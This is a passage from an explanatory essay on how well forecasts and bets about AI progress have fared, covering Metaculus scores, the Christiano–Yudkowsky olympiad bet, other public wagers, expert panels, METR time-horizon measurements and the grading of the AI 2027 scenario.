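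In a more systematic review in 2023, Mühlbacher and Scoblic of Metaculus's staff scored forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 that required a number or date. On the yes-or-no questions, the combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gave more weight to forecasters with good track records did better, at 0.182.

Critics had called the score of 0.207 "near chance" because always answering 50% scores 0.25. Mühlbacher and Scoblic replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, scores badly on uncertain questions. Forecasting an event's true probability $p$ gives an expected score of $p(1-p)$, which is worse than 0.207 when $p$ is between about 30% and 70%. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time.

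Being well calibrated is a good answer to the charge of guessing, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were useful, since someone who gives every event the same probability can also be well calibrated.

For questions with a numerical answer, they used the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

Here possible answers range from 0 to 1, $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the answer is at most $x$, and $y$ is the true answer. The term $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the average Brier score over every question of the form "will the answer be at most $x$?" The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats all answers as equally likely. This comparison is better evidence of skill than the yes-or-no result.

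An earlier outside check, Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, was less favorable. It looked at 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a deadline. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of a total that low would have been about 2.5%. AI questions are seldom independent, so Dillon considered this weak evidence of over-optimism.

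The crowd's Brier score on those 41 questions was 0.203. A forecaster who gave each one a 27% chance, the share that came true (11 of 41), would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. Nobody knew that share beforehand, but the comparison suggests that the crowd, like the experts in the 2016 survey, was not very good at telling which developments would come first.

Forecasters were also too sure of their numerical estimates. Only 2 of 16 true answers fell within the middle half of the forecast range, where about 8 should have fallen. Progress was faster than forecast in 8 of the 14 misses and slower in the other 6.

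These findings are consistent with the surprises about StarCraft and programming, because a crowd can underestimate what AI will be able to do in a few years and still overestimate how many questions will resolve "yes" in a single quarter. Most of Dillon's questions had short deadlines (half closed within 77 days), and some of the "no" answers had little to do with AI's abilities. In one case, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required submitting the result to a journal, and nobody did. In others, nobody seemed to have tried to meet the requirements.

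Even a well-written question needs someone to settle it. A man who had written many overdue AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't done so.

### When events overtake the criteria

The most closely watched AI questions on Metaculus are about general AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when a single system would be able to:

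- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

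In 2020 these tasks looked like a reasonable spread of abilities. By March 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick suggested that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. The question requires one system to complete all the tasks, but newer models should be able to match their predecessors.

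Around January 2025, the median forecast date on Metaculus was 11 December 2026. It slipped to October 2027 by October 2025 and to June 2028 by mid-2026. Later in 2026 it moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, with the question still open.

December 2026 has now arrived, and most of the delay comes from one old video game, Montezuma's Revenge, so the missed date doesn't show that AI has improved more slowly than people expected. In 2022, the 100-hour limit was a real technical obstacle, because the best system that the Metaculus essayist knew of had needed 1.2 billion frames to master the game, about 5,600 hours at 60 frames a second. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 makes it plausible that a current model could learn far faster, but someone would have to run the test. A judge would also have to decide whether a model that has read guides to the game is really learning it. Metaculus' *When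 will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a limit of 30 minutes, was also still open in late 2025.

A company could also meet the wording of the criteria by training one model specifically for these four tasks, even if that model was good at little else.

A later Metaculus question sets a higher standard. Its criteria include general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio and try to expose the machine. The median date was June 2033 in October 2025 and 8 November 2030 in a Metaculus listing from 2026. By December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave 15 April 2030. The harder question has drawn the original complaint too. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small prediction market, traders put the chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable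 calling the winning system AGI at 76%.

### Precise wording or a trusted judge

Lagerros and Goldhaber used three questions about how suddenly AI might transform the world to illustrate the trade-off between a question's importance and how clearly and soon it can be settled. "Will there be a slow take-off?" is important but too vague to settle. Whether world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year is a precise question, but the answer may be decades away. Whether a program as strong as AlphaStar will exist by the end of 2020 and use less than $10,000 of computing power can be settled quickly, but few people care about the answer.

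A question decided by a judge can stay closer to what people want to know. The judge can disregard a nationalised carmaker, consider what a lab could have done, and recognise when a criterion has become a technicality. Strict wording also encourages people to look for loopholes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complained that people on prediction markets and Metaculus keep "gaming resolution criteria".

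The main objection is that forecasters then have to predict how the judge will decide. The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve "yes" only if industry experts agreed. One trader refused to bet because industry experts are biased, and asked for a test that an AI either passes or fails. Another bet on "no" because of the game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. That was a sensible way to make money from strict criteria, but it is weak evidence of how capable AI would be.

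Judges seem most useful when they are chosen in advance, have no stake in the answer, and have a narrow question to decide, such as whether two benchmarks are equally difficult. They are least useful for deciding whether something is "really" AGI, because experts disagree about what the term means as well as about the facts.

Several precise questions are more informative than one, because a loophole or a cancelled contest is unlikely to spoil them all. Good forecasts used to be hard to get, which limited how many wordings one could try. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, so it is now practical to ask about the same ability in twenty different ways. People still have to write the questions and judge how they resolve.

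## Bets between people who disagree

A bet records a disagreement between particular people, whereas a forecasting question records what a crowd expects. The bettors first have to find an event whose odds differ under their theories.

In August 2026, five people bet on whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if real US GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. At those odds, MacAskill's side is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 20%, and Moll's side for anyone who puts it below. The bet therefore shows which side of 20% each person is on, but not how far from it, since someone at 21% and someone at 90% could both take MacAskill's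 side.

### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how abrupt AlphaGo's progress had been, and in late 2021 they looked for a bet about the future. Christiano expected AI to improve along fairly smooth trends and to speed up the economy a great deal before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought any given trend might continue or break.

Yudkowsky's view implied that there would be surprises but not where, which made it hard to find a bet. Christiano asked him to name surprising events and give them, say, a 20% chance. Christiano could then answer with 5%, and they could compare results once several had been settled. Yudkowsky replied that the future isn't that easy to predict. He doubted that he could find anything in the next five years that he would give 75% and Christiano would give 25%.

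Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about economic growth, but that disagreement made a poor bet. Christiano put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky expected AI to end the world before anything like that could happen, so he could win early only if the end was visibly close, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it easier to find something to bet on in mathematics. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs had a lot of room to improve. He said he wouldn't be surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, followed by an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano thought the chance of a gold by then was about 1%.

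The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants attempt three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Researchers had already proposed an "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that could win gold, so bettors already had much of the wording they needed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both arrived at their numbers quickly. Yudkowsky heard that Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, and said his own probability was at least double that. Christiano first said under 4% by the end of 2025. He then went through ten past exams and found that solving four problems is sometimes enough for gold. He could imagine a very good theorem prover winning gold on two of the exams, thought four more were difficult but possible, and ruled out the other four. He raised his estimate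 to 8% and said he deserved to lose some points for the original number.

### What would count

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the final predictions in February 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI had to work within the contest's time limits, and its developers had to build it before the contest so that it couldn't train on the questions. The Grand Challenge also required developers to publish their system beforehand, but Yudkowsky called this a foolish real-world obstacle, and Christiano agreed to ignore it.

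Christiano made a separate prediction, at 4%, that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the paper, but he thought it was better to commit to a rule:

- The hardest problem is normally problem 6.
- It is problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry.
- It is also problem 3 if problem 3 is combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 is algebra.

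He added this prediction because he had come to think a gold medal was a noisy measure. Some olympiad problems are hard for people but easy for machines. A program can turn many geometry problems into equations and solve them by brute-force calculation, and it can often do the same with inequalities in three variables. A developer with several contests to attempt might get one whose problems happened to suit its program.

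A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought Christiano had still underestimated this. A geometry solver alone could earn 14 of the 42 points on a typical paper. He argued that a dedicated program might solve five problems on the 2015 paper and score 35, even if it were nowhere near solving the sixth. He therefore thought gold was much more likely than Christiano's two numbers implied.

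The "hardest problem" rule had a similar flaw. Another reader pointed out that problem 3 in 2005 was an inequality that a program with the right tool could prove in one line. Christiano estimated a 2 to 3% chance that a three-variable inequality would be the hardest problem in any one year, or about 10% over four contests. If a serious attempt had an even chance of solving it, that possibility alone would account for his whole 4%. He kept the 4% and said that readers could fairly count it against him if AI won that way, though he would consider it a technicality.

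### One bit of credit

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. The unit was a *bit*, which doubles one forecaster's weight relative to the other's. The credit for an outcome is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts:

$$\text{if gold: } \log_2\frac{16}{8} = 1 \text{ bit to Yudkowsky} \qquad \text{if not: } \log_2\frac{92}{84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits to Christiano}$$

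Someone who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, but would trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. The second shift is smaller because Yudkowsky also thought a gold was unlikely, so he would have been only slightly wrong if it didn't happen.

A single bet like this can't be expected to settle much. Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bits by his own probability, and Christiano 0.04 by his. They would have needed about twenty such bets to expect one bit of evidence. Christiano had earlier suggested something like this, with eight bets at 4% against 12%. If none of the eight events happened, his relative weight would double, and if exactly one did, Yudkowsky's would rise by a factor of about 1.6. They never found seven more events to bet on.

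One reader thought even one bit was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question. He said he would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 after a gold. Christiano largely agreed. He kept the arithmetic as a natural way to keep score but withdrew the suggestion that onlookers should follow it.

### How the olympiad bet came out

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points between them, one short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had managed. But under Christiano's rule problem 6 wasn't the hardest that year, because it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, and the systems didn't solve problem 3. They also took up to three days on some problems, which would have broken the time limits.

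By early 2025, new models were good enough at mathematics that people wanted to try them on the 2024 olympiad problems. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether success would count. The market would resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had done it, but they had described slightly different events. Yudkowsky had originally talked about whether AI would have the technical capability by the end of 2025, which someone might show on old problems that the model had never seen. Christiano had required a system built before the contest. He joined the discussion and said in a single comment that he would now judge only by the 2025 olympiad. An expert council would have had to guess what the two men meant.

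OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an unreleased language model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind announced the same for a version of Gemini two days later. Both solved five of the six problems within the time limits and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Former medallists marked OpenAI's answers, while the olympiad's graders marked Google's. Yudkowsky had won under Christiano's terms. The market rose to 93% on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and Manifold resolved it on 9 December.

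Both companies' models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, while the Grand Challenge asked for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. That leaves room for a technical objection, but the two forecasters had not been disagreeing about the format, and the prose made the result more impressive. The worry in 2022 had been that a program would narrowly win gold with a geometry solver and a favorable set of problems. The models that won were instead language models that read the questions as the contestants did.

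Neither model solved problem 6, which was the hardest problem under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but he earned no credit for being right because Yudkowsky had never given a probability. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

The gap lasted a year, until the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026 that their systems had scored 100% at that year's olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

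Yudkowsky, who expected trends to break, won the bet, but the best AI scores rose by seven points a year, from 28 to 35 to 42. That looks more like the smooth progress Christiano expected than the sudden leap Yudkowsky had in mind. The comparison is rough because the 2024 systems were specialised and had days to work.

### An offer to anyone with short timelines

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study AI forecasting, thought this was overstated and invited anyone who agreed with it to bet against them. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven events. ("Timelines" are estimates of how long it will take to reach AGI.) Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of the events would happen by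 a deadline, at even odds for 1 January 2026 or 3 to 1 in their own favor for 1 January 2030.

| Event | Barnett's comment in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would easily get there in 3.5 years |
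| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the test's checks |
| Olympiad gold, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard it is |
| A robot that washes dishes, empties the dishwasher and stacks a cabinet at nearly human speed | "I still suspect we were fundamentally right" |
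| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote careful criteria. The robot had to make errors in less than 1% of tests, and the two would email its creators if people disagreed about a video of it. But Barnett hadn't looked closely at what the tests contained. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. He then downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He also realised that the 6.9% came from GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, which meant that much of the apparent leap came from researchers finally trying a bigger one. He cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50% and the 2030 bet to 25%.

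Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both conceded early, since the bet required two events from the list and none had clearly happened yet. They would have lost by the deadline anyway, because OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on a 500-problem sample of MATH in 2024 and the olympiad gold followed in July 2025. One reader who worked with robots had predicted that neither the olympiad gold nor the dishwashing robot would arrive even by 2030.

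Only two people took the offer. One bet $500 against $500 on 2026, and the other bet $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Barnett was later surprised that more people hadn't accepted, given how weak his predictions proved. But the offer was unattractive even to many people who thought he was wrong. The 2030 bet paid a winner 33% over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year, so an ordinary investment might do better. Anyone who expected AI to end the world, or to make money useless, had even less reason to wait for a payout.

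People have proposed ways around this. In a bet about the end of the world, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky will pay him back with a profit if the world is still here in 2030. Besiroglu suggested a chain of two-year contracts, so that nobody has to wait a decade to be paid.

The odds also didn't match the claim in dispute. In the 2030 version, betting that two or more of the events would happen was worthwhile only for someone who put the chance above 75%. The original post had claimed a 30% chance of something much more extreme, so someone could believe it and still turn the bet down. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at 3 to 1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

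After losing the bet, he moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. But he said his basic model of the delays, such as regulation and war, hadn't changed. He had also believed that AI could do well on many benchmarks long before it transformed the economy, and nothing on the list tested that.

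### Eight hours of work

Cole Wyeth, a researcher who was sceptical of language models, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, identified where they disagreed in a few messages. Kokotajlo asked whether Wyeth expected progress to level off on the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Wyeth expected progress to level off. Kokotajlo said that his own timelines would lengthen significantly if it did, and Wyeth said that he would become very worried if it didn't.

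Wyeth bet that no model would reach a horizon of eight hours by 2027. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*, so eight hours was 1.8 doublings away. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it had over the longer run, a model would reach eight hours around September 2026. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, a model would reach it around March 2026.

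Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the bet's threshold in February 2026, with an estimated 14.5 hours. For a couple of months Wyeth had expected to lose, but the score still surprised him. He conceded, and Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly and said he was sad that Wyeth had lost.

The score that settled the bet was unreliable. METR later found a mistake in its calculations, and the estimate fell to 12 hours, as tdko reported. Few of METR's 228 tasks were long, and *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that this left a wide margin of error, especially on the upper side. Wyeth could have waited for a better measurement, but that would only have delayed the payment, because models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

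Wyeth gave his reasons for the bet in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025). He argued that the graph had few points, that inventing important ideas takes people months or years, and that random tinkering with current methods wouldn't lead to AGI. In 2026 he added a note at the top saying that he seemed to have been wrong. He now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not, though he says the bet wasn't the main reason he changed his mind.

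Another sceptic shared Wyeth's doubts about AGI but would have taken Kokotajlo's side of the bet. He expected language models to keep getting better at the tasks they were already improving on, including METR's, without becoming generally intelligent. A third sceptic thought the time horizon could pass eight hours while models still couldn't replace a software engineer for a day. Wyeth's loss is not evidence against either of these views.

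METR's findings are consistent with that scepticism. METR (2026) notes that horizons are fairly similar in software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Wyeth and Kokotajlo bet on the domain where AI was strongest, so the result is good evidence about programming but much weaker evidence about AGI.

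### From the bet to the theory

A bet tests a theory only to the extent that the bettors based their odds on it. Christiano raised his probability of a gold from 4% to 8% after reading some old papers, without changing his view on smooth progress. If he had stayed at 4%, Yudkowsky would have won two bits instead of one, but the extra bit would have had nothing to do with whether AI progress is smooth.

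Christiano had said at the time that he couldn't easily base the prediction on a trend line, because so few people had worked on theorem proving that there was little to extrapolate from. He lost mostly because he underestimated how much effort and money would go into mathematics and language models. His loss is a fair reason to trust him somewhat less on similar questions, but only a weak reason to think that progress comes in jumps. The scores from 2024 to 2026 are slight evidence against jumps.

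The olympiad result is more informative about the pace of progress than about either man's theory. Yudkowsky won the bet after giving a gold medal a 16% chance, so he also expected it not to happen. Someone who had said 60% would have beaten him by almost two bits, more than he gained over Christiano. Christiano had treated a gold as evidence about timelines from the start, and had planned to raise his probability of very powerful AI by 2040 to about 40% if it happened.

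In all three settled bets, the side that expected less progress lost. This would be surprising if capabilities had been stalling, but the three results aren't independent. The same olympiad gold counts in two of them, and all three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check a model's answers automatically and train it on the results. People who doubted that AI would soon wash dishes did better. In hindsight, Barnett still thought he had been right about the robot, the only item on his list that required handling everyday objects in an ordinary kitchen.

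## Benchmark scores and trend lines in place of single events

A bet records only a win or a loss, which discards most of the information. Wyeth lost his bet against an eight-hour time horizon when a model reached about 12 hours, but he would also have lost at nine hours or ninety. A forecast of a benchmark score for a given date can instead be judged by how far off it was. Each new model also adds a score to compare with the earlier trend. Scores that stay on the trend are evidence that capabilities are still growing at the old rate, and scores that fall below it are an early sign of slowing.

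### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts of this kind about once a month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, it includes over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. It also has 60 "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Members of the public answer the same questions.

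Each survey has its own themes, such as robotics or AI research, and panellists give their reasoning as well as numbers. The same people answer repeatedly, so the institute can tell whether they have changed their minds, which is hard to do with the AI Impacts surveys.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared his forecasts with events:

| Measure | Forecasts for the end of 2026 | Best result |
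|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard): difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Median expert: 3.4 hours; median superforecaster: 3.5; Todd: 6 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |

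The panel's forecast for task length was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best model's task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

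The programming result rests on very few problems, although it looks just as decisive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected scores to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the best score from 7% to 33%, but the share of problems solved by at least one model rose only from 20% to 33%. Todd's figure of 53% would be eight problems.

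Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. The main exception was company leaders, who he thinks were only a little too optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings.

Another group did much better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom came from the social media followers and newsletter readers of a group called AI Digest:

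| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

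Half of this group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were more willing than most people to forecast steep rises. But within the group, the forecasts of people with such short timelines were no more accurate than the rest. The group forecast some benchmark scores too high and others too low, so the claim that everyone underestimates AI is too strong. The group's largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure.

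### Why 2% to 4% can be a big step

Todd says one of his mistakes was misjudging the size of steps on a benchmark. He came to see a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

The reason is that most tests have a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. A model that improves steadily solves hardly any at first, then many in quick succession, and then picks off the last few slowly. Its score follows an S-shaped curve. A better measure of progress on such a curve is the odds of a correct answer, $s/(1-s)$ for a score of $s$:

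| Rise in score | Change in odds | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1:49 to 1:24 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 1:9 to 1:7.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 1:9 to 1:4 | 2.25 |
| 80% to 90% | 4:1 to 9:1 | 2.25 |

If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, it will reach 18% after eight periods if it keeps gaining two points per period, but 84% if the odds of a correct answer keep doubling. On a test of 100 questions, though, the first rise is only two extra correct answers, which could easily be luck.

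A forecaster still has to choose which past period to extrapolate from. FrontierMath scores went from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and reached about 41% a year later. If the starting point is 24%, the odds of solving a problem roughly doubled in 2025, and another year of the same growth would give about 60% at the end of 2026. Starting from 2%, the odds rose more than thirtyfold, which would give about 96% if repeated. If all of these scores cover comparable problems, the 94% in September is much closer to the second projection. Before that result, though, a forecaster could reasonably have treated o3 as a one-off jump.

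The same choice explains most of the gap between Todd and the other panellists on task length. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by December means doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate. Doubling every four months, the more recent rate, gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. He says his earlier forecasts were often halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the fast one would last. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well different curves predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

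### Time horizons

METR's measure starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies on estimates or on times from test runs. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

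Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is $h \times 0.25^{1/\beta}$, so a model with a time horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also does not have an even chance of completing every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon falls between 90 minutes and three hours. On tasks in that range, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

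In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made seven weeks earlier. In mid-January, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, in case the recent speed-up was real, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

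Claude Opus 4.6, the model that made Wyeth lose his bet, then reached about 12 hours in February. That was still below 24 hours, so the forecast hadn't strictly failed. But Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would struggle with half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and she raised her guess for December to over 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate was weak support for such a large change, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above Opus 4.5's result, and the high end is well beyond what Cotra had expected by December. The results on individual tasks were more informative. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra had also seen AI agents complete precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks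 or months.

The interval was so wide mainly because METR had few long tasks, and none over 30 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that with so little data on long tasks, results on easy tasks can distort the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to just over seven hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

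The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated every task's length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affects only the long tasks could still change the trend, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

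Equal multiples of the horizon also aren't always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold rises. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't affect the rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, because both models' horizons were already past 30 minutes.

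### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted the course of AI in unusual detail, including benchmark scores, revenues and company valuations. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace they had predicted. Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

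The overall figure covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The grade also depends on how it is calculated. The 65% figure weights predictions by category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse guide. For time horizons, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error.

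If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take about 32 months. The final stage, in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect this stage somewhat later, because they think growth in computing power and staff will slow.

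A pace 65% as fast as predicted is a clear miss for a forecast, but *AI 2027* predicted an exceptionally fast rise. About two-thirds of that pace is still very rapid and would be hard to explain if progress were stalling.

### Are benchmarks running out?

Most of these examples involve saturation. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 94% in under two years, and a forecaster can learn little more from the remaining six points. METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated.

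Replacing a test is getting slower and more expensive. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, plus the time needed to write the tasks. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to measure each model, and in May it had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A trend line can therefore omit the newest models.

On an Epoch AI podcast, the host put to two of Epoch's benchmark developers the pessimists' case that most tests last only months, that good ones cost millions of dollars, and that AI may solve a new one before its developers have finished it. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, replied that people had felt this way before, when GPT-4 and then reasoning models made older tests too easy. The science test GPQA appeared in late 2023 and lasted about two years. Burnham suggested releasing a few sample problems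 first to check cheaply whether a test is hard enough.

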